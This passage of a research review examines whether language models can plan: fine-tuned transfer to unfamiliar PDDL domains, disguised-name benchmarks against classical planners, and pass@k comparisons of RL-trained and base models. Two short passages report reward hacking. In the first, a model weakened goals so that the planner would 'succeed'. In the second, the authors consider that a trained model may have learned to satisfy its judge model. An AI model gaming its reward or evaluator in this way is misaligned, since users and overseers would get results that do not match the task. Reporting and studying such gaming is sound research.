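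The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 92% in Blocksworld, but this doesn't show that reinforcement learning repaired the earlier 4% score. That score came from the compact-format model after three passes of supervised training, whereas reinforcement learning started from the same model after one. The difference in supervised training may also explain the checker-reward model's 14% in Parking. The standard model scored only 10% there after one pass, so Parking may simply need more supervised training. With reinforcement learning, the model reached about 80% in familiar domains in half as many passes, though each pass took about five times as long. Reinforcement learning made no difference in Rover or Briefcase.

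### Legal moves that lead nowhere

Belcamino and his co-authors found that the failed plans in the new domains had correct syntax and relatively few illegal actions. The model usually went in loops or wandered without getting closer to the goal. It had evidently learned to mostly follow the rules in an unfamiliar domain file, but not to choose actions that led toward the goal.

*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* measures this gap. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct on problems from eight domains, written in English, and tested it on two domains absent from the fine-tuning data, Hanoi (moving discs between pegs) and Storage (moving crates with hoists). The test plans were no longer than those in training. The researchers tried several additions to ordinary SFT, including shuffling the sentences in each problem description and having the model write extra text beside each action.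 The table gives the percentage of plans in the new domains whose actions were all legal, and the percentage that also reached the goal.

| Training | All actions legal | Valid plan |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 20.1 | 0 |
| SFT with shuffled descriptions | 75.5 | 0 |
| Shuffled, and the model states each action's conditions and effects | 100 | 0 |
| Shuffled, and the model restates the goal and counts the steps left | 53.4 | 5.5 |
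| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 23.0 | 12.5 |
| SFT with practice at correcting errors, then reinforcement learning | 71.5 | 0 |

In domains it had not been trained on, one model wrote only legal plans, but none of them reached the goal. The version that tracked the goal broke more rules but solved a few problems. The researchers describe goal-tracking as harmful because it cut success on longer problems in familiar domains from 35.0% to 12.1%. But among the models trained without reinforcement learning, only the goal-tracking version solved any problems in the new domains, which suggests that the other supervised models did not track progress towards the goal.

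The same split appears within a single domain. Emami and colleagues fine-tuned some models on plans from a conventional planner and others on random walks, in which a program makes a few random legal moves and uses the resulting state as the goal. They tested both on problems with 6 to 10 blocks. The random-walk models never reached a goal, although 51% to 72% of their plans contained only legal actions. The models trained on the planner's solutions reached the goal in 59% of six-block problems, 14% of eight-block problems and 6% of ten-block problems, with large differences between training runs.

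To check whether the models had encoded the rules, Emami and his co-authors also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to predict whether a proposed action was legal. The probes were almost always right, even on problems with more blocks than the models had trained on. Other probes accurately predicted whether the hand was empty but did poorly at predicting which block sat on which. The researchers call this partial recovery of the domain's rules, but they did not test whether the models used this information to choose actions.

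The researchers also tested whether, at a random point in a plan, a model gave every legal next action a higher probability than every illegal one. Random-walk models passed about 81% of the time and those trained on planner solutions only about 9%, even though the random-walk models were worse at reaching goals on larger problems. The planner's solutions contain only useful moves, so training on them does not teach a model to make other legal moves probable.

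Kambhampati's distinction between knowing about planning and assembling a plan fits these results well. Training on sequences of actions can teach a model the rules of a domain thoroughly, as Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) showed in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*. They trained transformers from scratch to tell legal sequences from illegal ones in five domains, then extracted the rules and gave them to a conventional planner, which solved problems with new starting points and goals. The planner did the searching in that system, whereas a fine-tuned language model that writes a plan directly has to learn the rules and do the searching itself.

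Knowledge of the rules doesn't always transfer to new domains. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) reports on models trained to predict which situation follows an action. For new problems in a familiar domain, the right situation was among the model's top five candidates 54.6% of the time. In unfamiliar domains the figure was 6.6%, less than three percentage points above chance. It rose only to 9.2% when models were trained on eight domains and tested on a ninth.

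### Results that look more like transfer

The 12.5% success rate after reinforcement learning in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* is the best evidence among these studies that a fine-tuned model can write plans in a new domain. The researchers further trained the ordinary SFT model on a tenth of their long problems, which come from the eight familiar domains and have plans of 17 to 32 actions. A valid plan earned a reward of 1. An invalid plan could earn partial credit for the longest unbroken run of actions it shared with a reference plan. If the reference had seven actions and the longest shared run had three, the reward was 3/7.

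This training also raised success on the remaining long problems from 34.8% to 41.5%. SFT on the same extra problems raised it only to 37.7%, so more data can't explain the whole gain on these problems. The researchers take the successes in Hanoi and Storage as evidence of general planning strategies, and nothing in the reward referred to either domain. But the result is fragile, since the same method produced no valid plans in the new domains when it started from a model trained to correct its errors. The 12.5% is also an average over two domains, and solutions to one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, are common on the web, so reinforcement learning may have brought out something the model had learned in pretraining.

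Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, report much higher scores and say that their method, PDDL-Instruct, generalises across domains. It first trains a model to explain why each action in a given plan is legal or illegal. The model then writes its own plans, stating the full situation before and after every action. VAL checks each step, and the model trains on the feedback for up to 15 rounds. It gets no feedback at test time. On 100 problems per domain, Llama-3-8B improved from 28% to 94% on Blocksworld, from 11% to 79% on Logistics, and from 1% to 64% on Mystery Blocksworld, which uses misleading names. Detailed feedback on what was wrong with a step worked better than a bare verdict, especially on Mystery Blocksworld, where the difference was 15 points.

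These scores show that explicitly tracking the situation can help a great deal, but they are weak evidence of transfer. Verma and his co-authors infer generalisation from the improvement in all three domains, which isn't the same as training on some domains and testing on another. Their sample training prompts come from Blocksworld, which is also a test domain. One of those samples also has a planning error in an explanation meant to teach logical checking. It presents picking up A, stacking it on B, picking up B and stacking it on C as the correct way to get A on B and B on C. VAL would reject the third action, because A is on top of B. Early planning programs made the same mistake.

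In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a model based on Qwen2.5-7B to translate problems from English into PDDL files, and left the planning to a conventional planner. The same network also learns to predict whether the planner will succeed and to repair files that fail. They trained it by reinforcement learning on the planner's results, without any human-written PDDL examples. It averaged a 70.8% success rate across four PlanBench domains, with 71% on Mystery Blocksworld.

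The planner can only solve the problem it receives, so a model can appear to succeed by changing the task. When the researchers rewarded a model only for the planner's success, 35.7% of its apparent successes didn't match the original task, often because the model had weakened the goal. With the full method, this share was 6.4%.

The researchers also tested the model, without further training, on tasks outside PlanBench. It scored 90% on ProntoQA, a test of logical deduction, 48% on trip planning and 40% on calendar scheduling. GPT-4o, a stronger model, scored 66%, 8% and 34% when prompted to reason step by step. The fair comparison for transfer is with Qwen2.5-7B before this training, but the results on these three tasks don't include it. The difference from GPT-4o on calendar scheduling is also within the margin of error. If the gains are real, they show that skill at stating a problem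 formally can carry over to new kinds of problem. They are little evidence that the model itself can find a plan, since the search takes place outside it.

### Why the results differ

The largest differences between these studies' results come from what they count as new and what they ask the model to do. Models scored above 90% on new problems in domains they had practised, or probably had. The scores of 40% to 90% on new tasks are from a system that includes a conventional planner. Models that had to write the plan themselves in a domain absent from their fine-tuning scored 0%, 5.5% and 12.5%.

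Several differences could explain why *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* found some transfer and Belcamino and colleagues found none. The model that transferred was four times as large and was given problems in English instead of PDDL. Its reinforcement learning also used longer problems than its supervised training, so the model couldn't succeed just by repeating what it already did well. Belcamino's team gave a small reward to plans that could be executed but didn't reach the goal, which slightly encouraged the wandering they later observed. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

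For learning to plan from an unfamiliar domain file, the number of training domains may matter more than the number of examples. The forty thousand examples cover only ten domains. In the standard format, every Blocksworld example has the same domain file, so a model can ignore the rules in the prompt without performing any worse. Anonymising the names forces the model to use the file, but only to identify which of the ten sets of rules it contains. Belcamino and his co-authors accept that transferable planning might emerge only with many more domains, or in a larger model.

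Their model also had to give the plan directly. It couldn't try a sequence of actions, detect a loop and start again, as a person might in Rover. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a model trained to write long reasoning traces would do.

### Whether failure to transfer means retrieval

A score of 0% in new domains is strong evidence that this fine-tuning did not give Qwen3-1.7B a general planning procedure that it could use in a single attempt. The score isn't evidence that the model retrieves stored plans, because a model that had learned a perfect procedure for each of the ten domains would also fail in Rover. The three remaining explanations for a correct plan (a stored answer, an adapted case and a domain-specific procedure) all predict a score of 0% in new domains.

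Exact recall can't explain the in-domain success of Belcamino and colleagues' anonymised model, because they removed duplicate problems and the names changed every time. Telling whether a model adapts examples it has seen or follows a domain-specific procedure requires larger problems in a familiar domain. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, success on Blocksworld fell from 98.5% for plans of 3 to 16 actions to 13.5% for plans of 17 to 32. If the model had been following a sound procedure with occasional random slips, tripling the length of the plans would have reduced success only to about 96%. The much steeper fall shows that whatever the model had learned stopped working reliably beyond the plan lengths it was trained on.

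Failure on longer plans favours the view that models adapt training cases or learn a procedure with a narrow range, but models can also fail on long outputs for reasons unrelated to planning, such as a learned tendency to stop after a familiar number of steps. One model that wrote out its goal and each action's effects succeeded on 23.8% of long plans, but on 54.2% when it was given the first 15 correct actions, which left a remainder of familiar length. The training plans may also be poor examples to learn from. Bohnet's team used the shortest possible plans, which get much harder to find as blocks are added. A model that imitates them never sees the simple procedure that would work for any number of blocks.

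Changing the content of the training examples can extend the range of problems a model solves. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on Blocksworld plans of up to 16 actions and tested it on problems needing up to 42. Trained only on correct plans, it solved 29.4% of them. The researchers then let the model explore, used a checker to label its successful and failed attempts, and trained it to continue, finish or return to an earlier step, which raised the figure to 50.4%. (The paper's abstract gives the gain as 13 points, but its detailed results show 21.) Backtracking contributed to only about 11% of the problems that the second version solved and the first did not, so most of the improvement probably came from training on a wider range of situations. Even the second version failed about half the test problems in Blocksworld, the only domain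 it was trained on.

None of these experiments shows when the model gained its ability. Rover, Briefcase, Hanoi and Storage were new to the fine-tuning, but they are public domains, so the model had probably seen them in pretraining. Belcamino and colleagues found that reinforcement learning failed when it started from the original Qwen3-1.7B, because the model so rarely earned a reward, but worked after one pass of supervised training. That pass could have taught the model to plan in the ten domains, or little more than how to write a plan that VAL accepts.

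## Whether reasoning models can plan when names are disguised

The fine-tuned planners that failed in unfamiliar domains had to write their plans without writing out any reasoning first. Developers train reasoning models, largely through reinforcement learning, to write a long trace before answering, so these models can correct themselves. If they still only retrieve, disguising the names in a problem should lower their performance about as much as it lowered GPT-4's.

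### From GPT-4 to o1

Valmeekam and colleagues included problems with disguised names in PlanBench because ordinary names let a model draw on what it has read about blocks and trucks, which might be enough to write a plausible plan without using the rules in the prompt. GPT-4 solved 34% of the 600 Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks, but only 4% of them in the disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld.

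*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* reports a follow-up test in which the researchers told GPT-4 which ordinary word each disguised word stood for. GPT-4 could have translated the problem, solved it as usual and translated the plan back, but its score rose only to 10%. Failing to recognize the disguised words was therefore not its only difficulty. It could often translate and sometimes plan, but it seldom did both in sequence.

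Later chat models improved on ordinary Blocksworld but not much on the disguised version. By September 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had solved 62.6% of the problems with ordinary names, but none of the ten conventional chat models in the comparison reached 5% with misleading names. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names, and 37.3% of those with random strings as names. The random-string set also replaced the English prompt with PDDL files, so the names may not explain all of the drop from 52.8% to 37.3%.

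*Planning in Strawberry Fields* found a similar pattern in Logistics, where o1-preview solved 94% of problems with ordinary names and 52% with random strings. In Blocksworld, the same change reduced the cheaper o1-mini's score from 56.6% to 3.5%. Even with ordinary names, o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 longer Blocksworld problems, whose shortest plans had 20 to 40 actions, although a cap on the length of its hidden reasoning trace may have lowered its score.

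In both papers, Kambhampati and his co-authors acknowledge a change, describing earlier models as approximate retrievers but o1 as an "approximate reasoner". They object mainly to o1's price and unreliability. Running o1-preview on 100 problems cost about $42, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. A conventional planner called Fast Downward solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

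### A contest with the best planning programs

PlanBench's main test set became too easy for the strongest models, at least with ordinary names. Corrêa and colleagues generated new, much harder tasks based on the 2023 International Planning Competition. Their largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some tasks need plans of over 1,000 actions.

Each model received the PDDL domain and task files, a solved example from each of two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and the validator VAL checked its plan. In the disguised version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects. The baselines were three conventional planners, including two winners from the 2023 competition, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

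The table shows how many tasks each planner solved in the May 2026 version of the study, first with ordinary names and then with disguised ones. Scorpion Maidu was the strongest of the three planners overall, and disguising the names made no difference to its results.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 → 31 | 21 → 12 | 19 → 3 |
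| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 → 40 | 38 → 33 | 33 → 28 |
| Floortile (painting tiles) | 21 | 25 → 18 | 10 → 3 | 5 → 0 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 → 35 | 35 → 28 | 27 → 14 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 → 15 | 14 → 10 | 9 → 5 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 → 14 | 15 → 7 | 10 → 0 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 → 44 | 45 → 38 | 38 → 34 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 → 34 | 27 → 21 | 16 → 9 |
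| **Total out of 360** | **234** | **245 → 231** | **205 → 152** | **157 → 93** |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more tasks than the best planner when names were ordinary and slightly fewer when they were disguised. Older OpenAI models did far worse. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with ordinary names and none with disguised names, and GPT-3.5 solved none of either kind.

Small differences in these results mean little, because each model had only one attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with meaningful ones, which is probably luck. Its lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is close to a tie, and choosing the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks. But even a tie is remarkable for a system that wasn't designed as a planner, on tasks far larger than the five-block problems GPT-4 failed to solve.

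The planners still have a clear lead in Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban. The models do best in Childsnack and Spanner, where the same pattern of actions repeats many times. In Blocksworld, Gemini's traces often describe putting every block on the table and then building the towers, which avoids most of the search. Sokoban has no such shortcut, because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push can make the goal unreachable. Miconic requires little search, since each passenger only has to be taken to the right floor, but its plans can exceed 1,400 actions, and the models probably lose track partway through.

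The planners run on a single processor core and typically solve a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Corrêa and his co-authors estimate that the language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer traces when the names were disguised, and some reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. It evidently needed less reasoning with the original names, even in domains where it could solve tasks without them.

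### Recognising a domain through its disguise

Renaming leaves a problem's structure intact, so a model can still recognize Sokoban from a grid with objects to push. Corrêa's team looked for signs of this in Gemini 3.1 Pro's traces. The model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

With the names disguised, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks overall in the four domains it identified, and seven fewer in the four it didn't. Its total fell from 104 to 97 in the first group and from 141 to 134 in the second, where it lost four tasks in Childsnack and one each in Miconic, Rovers and Spanner. If recognition explained its success on disguised tasks, its score should have collapsed in the domains it didn't identify. The results therefore support the conclusion of Corrêa and his co-authors that the model's ability "is not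 reducible to domain recall".

This check could miss cases where a model recognised the disguised domain. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's public interface returns only a high-level summary of a Gemini trace, so Gemini might have recognised a domain without the summary mentioning it. A model could also use a procedure it had learned for lifts without ever naming Miconic, the lift-planning domain.

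Unlike Gemini, the other two models lost more in the four domains that Gemini recognised. In those domains, GPT-5 fell from 73 solved tasks to 43 and DeepSeek-R1 from 50 to 12. In the other four, GPT-5 fell from 132 to 109 and DeepSeek-R1 from 107 to 81. Retrieval could explain this difference, because models that had learned a lot about Blocksworld and Sokoban under their usual names would lose most there when the names disappeared. But the domains also differ in difficulty, and no one checked which of them GPT-5 recognised. Gemini's results are therefore much stronger evidence against dependence on names than those of the other two models.

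### Finding the shortest plan

VAL accepts wasteful plans, so a model can pass with a crude procedure. Bohnet, Mozer and their co-authors at Google DeepMind asked instead whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest plan. They used Blocksworld problems in which the goal is a single tower made from blocks that start in different towers. The block at the bottom of the goal tower is already on the table. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of goal blocks and $\text{depth}(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of block $b$, the shortest plan has

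$$C_{\text{opt}} = \sum_{b \in \mathcal{T}} 2 \cdot \text{depth}(b) + 2(|\mathcal{T}| - 1)$$

actions. Moving each obstructing block to the table takes two actions, and so does placing each goal block after the first. In the smallest problem of one series, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover one and three cover the other, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions.

The researchers also tried a more thorough disguise than renaming. They turned the table into the root of a graph, each block into a node, and each action into a rule for detaching or attaching a node. Nothing in the new prompt resembles stacking, but every move in one version has an exact counterpart in the other.

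With ordinary blocks, Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with over 100 goal blocks. In the graph version, it also found shortest plans, but began to fail occasionally at about 90 goal blocks and consistently beyond 150. Remembered phrases about blocks can't explain its success in the graph version, but a general procedure for taking apart branching structures could, and the model may well have learned one from programming texts.

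These problems are also easier than their size suggests. A solver only has to find each goal block, clear it and stack it, and doing so gives the shortest plan. The conventional planners, which search without this shortcut, failed beyond about 25 goal blocks, but they had only 60 seconds per problem. When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, so that the order of clearing mattered, Gemini still solved about 58% of problems, but its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% too long. It found the shortest plan for only 10% of the problems, compared with 21% in the easier version. The 21% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of near-perfect optimality. The results suggest that Gemini has a good procedure for a limited range of problems more than an ability to search for the best plan.

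When Gemini's plans were correct, its trace grew steadily with the length of the shortest plan, by about 47 tokens per action. Simply recalling answers would not require a longer trace for longer plans. The growth is consistent with tracking the blocks one step at a time, but also with writing out each action several times before answering.

### Studies in which small changes cause large losses

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report that planning ability is fragile, and it matters which models they tested. Debnath and colleagues gave 40 Blocksworld problems to Qwen 2.5-72B, an older chat model without reasoning training, and gradually replaced the names with meaningless ones. Its success rate fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with all names replaced. With so few problems, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 52–80% and 26–55%.

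The prompt required Qwen to return only the final plan, within 2,048 tokens, so it could not write a long reasoning trace. A plan also failed if it misspelled a single made-up name, and the additional failures came from malformed and illegal actions. Some of the loss could therefore come from trouble copying the made-up names. The experiment is good evidence that names affect how a model of this kind performs, but it provides little evidence about Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.

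In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on planning problems with one sentence added to each. Suppose a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block stands beside them, and the goal is to swap red and blue. This normally takes four actions, but it takes six if the added sentence says that moving the red block requires moving the yellow one immediately afterwards. The usual Blocksworld procedure breaks this rule, so a model can't succeed by applying that procedure unchanged.

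Constraints like this often halved success rates, both for models that wrote plans and for models that translated the problem into a formal language for a planner. Even the strongest model, Gemini-3-Flash, lost around 30%. Unlike most of the other models, it held up when the researchers increased the number of blocks to 50 without adding a constraint.

These results are a reason not to treat success in Blocksworld as evidence of a general ability to plan. But they don't isolate the effect of retrieval, because adding a constraint changes the problem itself as well as how familiar it is. The new plan may be longer, and sometimes no plan exists. Some of the added sentences also contradict the original description, for instance by saying that all the blocks are on the table when the description put one on top of another. The models might do badly because they rely on familiar solutions, because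 the tasks are harder, or because the descriptions are contradictory. To separate these explanations, researchers would need ordinary problems that match the constrained ones in difficulty.

### Following the rules and surveying the possibilities

Models can also plan unevenly because planning draws on more than one skill. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,040 questions about planning problems from 13 domains in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. Some questions concern single steps, such as which actions are legal now or what an action changes. Others concern all possible sequences of actions, such as which facts can ever become true, or which facts every successful plan must make true at some point.

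The researchers fitted statistical models from educational testing to the answers. In the version that fitted best, a model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly with probability

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_{i1} - b_{j1}) \times \sigma(\theta_{i2} - b_{j2}),$$

where $\theta_{i1}$ and $\theta_{i2}$ are the model's levels of two skills, $b_{j1}$ and $b_{j2}$ are the question's difficulty in each, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The multiplication means that one skill can't make up for the other. A model with values of 0.9 and 0.2 succeeds 18% of the time, and raising the 0.9 to 0.99 only brings it to about 20%.

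Larger models and longer traces improved what the researchers call operational reasoning, the skill of handling single steps, but hardly improved structural enumeration, the skill of surveying what is possible. Assuming two skills instead of one raised the accuracy of predictions on unseen answers only from 84.7% to 86.1%, so the skills may not be as separate as their names suggest.

To test the interpretation, the team gave Qwen3.5-27B the complete survey of possible situations. Its accuracy on questions about which facts can become true rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When it had to write a program to produce the survey, accuracy fell to 35.4%. This suggests the model can use a survey but can't reliably make one. However, the complete survey barely helped with the hardest questions, about which actions can ever become legal (6.9% to 10.0%), and didn't help at all with questions about which facts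 every plan must make true, so the model's difficulty must involve more than producing the survey.

The largest models in the study have 27 billion parameters, and its authors acknowledge that much larger ones may behave differently. Planning also doesn't always require enumerating the possible arrangements. For example, someone who puts every block on the table before building never needs to know which arrangements are reachable. Gemini could therefore be weak at enumeration and still score highly in Childsnack and Spanner. That weakness might also help explain its lower scores in Sokoban.

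Problems with no solution require this skill, because recognising them means ruling out every possible sequence of actions, either one by one or with a general argument. The o1-preview model correctly identified only 27% of 100 impossible Blocksworld problems, and for 54% it produced a full plan anyway. With random names, it identified 16% and also wrongly declared 11.5% of solvable problems impossible. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026), models recognised impossible tasks in under 9% of attempts, but the study deliberately used models without reasoning training (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and their smaller versions). Nobody seems to have repeated these tests with models as strong as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

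### What a disguise can prove

Success on freshly disguised problems rules out exact recall, but it doesn't show that a model can plan in unfamiliar domains. The small model that Belcamino and colleagues fine-tuned handled random names in most of its training domains but solved no problems in two new ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro might likewise have a separate procedure for each of the eight competition domains, all of which were public before its training. Gemini stays accurate under a fresh disguise and on very long problems, which is part of what would count most heavily against Kambhampati's view. No one outside Google can tell whether it would also do so in a domain absent from all of its training.

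A fall in the score is also ambiguous, because it shows that the names were helping but not how. They may call up a memorised plan, suggest which action to consider next, or make it easier to keep track of 50 objects. Only the first is retrieval of an answer. However, the scores of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by very different amounts on the same tasks, which shows that dependence on names isn't a fixed property of language models.

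None of this shows when the models gained the ability. Corrêa and colleagues think OpenAI's specific training for reasoning probably explains the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. That is plausible, but the two models may also differ in size, pretraining data and much else that OpenAI hasn't published. Even if reasoning training did cause the jump, it could have either taught GPT-5 to plan or made it reliably use procedures that its base model already followed in, say, one attempt in a thousand.

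The missing control is a base model tested many times on each of the same disguised tasks. OpenAI and Google don't release theirs, but DeepSeek has published both R1 and the base model it trained R1 from. If that base model occasionally solved the 93 disguised tasks that R1 solved, luck would be an unlikely explanation for the longer plans, and the case for elicitation would be much stronger.

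## Whether the base model could already solve the problems, given enough attempts

Most comparisons of base and trained models over many attempts use mathematics or programming problems. In the most influential one, Yue and colleagues found that models trained with RLVR solve more problems than their base models when each gets one attempt, but that the base models catch up and then solve more as the number of attempts grows. They conclude that current RLVR helps a model find solutions it could already produce and doesn't add new ones. Critics question how much the base models' extra successes matter and whether different training would change the result.

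### How the curves cross

The mathematics experiments used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers compared each one with a version that another team had trained directly from it by reinforcement learning on GSM8K and MATH problems. The models attempted each test problem 128 or 1,024 times, at a temperature of 0.6 and with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. The base models got no worked examples in the prompt, although such examples usually help them.

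The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems and free-form answers, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Results were similar in programming and visual mathematics, though those runs started from models that had already been through some post-training.

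Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. Its trained version has a 60% chance on 70% of the problems and no chance on the rest. After k independent attempts at each problem, the expected share solved is $1 - 0.98^k$ for the base model and $0.7 \times (1 - 0.4^k)$ for the trained model.

| Attempts per problem | Base model (%) | Trained model (%) |
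|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 42 |
| 8 | 15 | 70 |
| 32 | 48 | 70 |
| 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 128 | 92 | 70 |

The trained model solves nearly all the problems it ever will within eight attempts, while the base model needs 60 attempts to solve as many. The trained model is the better choice for a single answer, but someone with an automatic checker and plenty of computing power might prefer the base model.

Yue and colleagues also watched the gap develop by training Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

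| Training steps | Training problems, k = 1 | Training problems, k = 256 | New problems, k = 1 | New problems, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Coverage (the share of problems solved within k attempts, for large k) fell even on the problems the model was practising. But the early losses were small and depended on the algorithm. One of the six algorithms compared, Reinforce++, left the model about half a point ahead of the base model at k = 256 on all three sets of problems. The trained model therefore roughly matched the base model's coverage at first, and fell clearly behind with more training.

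Some later reports of a crossing rest on very little data. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points but cut its score at k = 64 from 0.667 to 0.633, a result it calls "decisive." Those scores would match solving 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the reversal may be due to a single problem.

### Are the solutions the same?

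On AIME 2024, Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems, including all 19 that its trained version solved. Similar totals alone would not show this overlap, because the two models could have solved different problems.

They then tested whether the trained model's solutions would surprise the base model, using perplexity. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a problem $x$, this is

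$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big),$$

and a lower value means that the model finds the text more predictable. The researchers drew 16 answers from each model to two AIME problems. The trained model's answers had about the same perplexity, under the base model, as the more predictable of the base model's own answers. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths already existed in the base model.

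A sample of two problems is small, and perplexity, which averages over tokens, can hide a few decisive choices. Suppose a 1,000-token answer contains ten tokens that are each ten times less likely under the base model than its usual choice. The base model is then ten billion times less likely to write that answer, but the perplexity rises by only about 2%. This worry is realistic because reinforcement learning seems to change only a small share of a model's token choices.

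The researchers also checked the reasoning behind rare successes. For GSM8K, they read every response that reached the right final answer on problems the model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On the hardest AIME problems, excluding those that were easy to guess, the base model had valid reasoning for five of six and the trained model for four of six. The base model's count leaves out a seventh problem that was ambiguous.

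Marking such solutions isn't simple, though. The paper prints two base-model answers to AIME problems as examples of correct reasoning. In one, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then treats 437 plus 468 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, and the model reaches the right answer, 73. Its method is sound, but a strict marker would fail the solution.

### What distillation adds

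Yue and colleagues showed that pass@k can also detect a gain in coverage. They tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had distilled from its stronger reasoning model R1, using SFT on R1's reasoning traces. The distilled model solved clearly more problems than its base model at every k they tested, whereas reinforcement learning on the same base model did not widen its coverage. This comparison serves as a control because it shows that the base model does not outperform every fine-tuned version of itself at large k.

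*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and reinforcement learning more fairly, by training the same base model on the same problems, about 103,000 of them, with each method. On Minerva, the model trained by reinforcement learning led with one attempt, 40.8% to 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the SFT model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the reinforcement learning model 55.2%. SFT maintained or raised coverage on all six tests, while reinforcement learning lowered it on four.

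SFT has an advantage here because a worked solution contains far more information than a verdict of right or wrong. Yue et al. argue that distillation gives the student new reasoning patterns from its teacher. But the teacher, R1, was itself trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, so distillation may pass on patterns that reinforcement learning produced in a larger model.

### Counting only sound reasoning

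AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would solve about 64% of AIME problems within 1,024 attempts, and over 99.9% within 8,192. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a correct final answer after thousands of attempts is still weak evidence that a model can solve the problem. For example, *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached 100% within 8,192 attempts on a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values.

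*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) excluded lucky answers by counting a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another team had trained from that base model by reinforcement learning on 17,000 mathematics problems. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek judged each solution three times. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model again overtook the trained model as k grew. Under the stricter count, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger for 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended.

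The stricter count excludes right answers reached through faulty reasoning. In a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, for example, the base model assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced its centre, yet arrived at the right answer, 480.

The judge is the weak point of this method. Wen and colleagues used a model as the judge because checking so many solutions by hand would have been impractical, although they did inspect many of its verdicts. Running the same judge three times doesn't remove errors it makes consistently. Wen and colleagues also mention that the trained model may instead have learned to write reasoning in which this judge finds no mistakes.

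The trained model didn't do better on every benchmark under the stricter count. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the base model also found sound solutions given enough attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, and the researchers think this is probably because it had trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Some of its reasoning was also still flawed after training, even on training problems that it learned to answer correctly almost every time. The judge typically accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of the correct answers to those problems.

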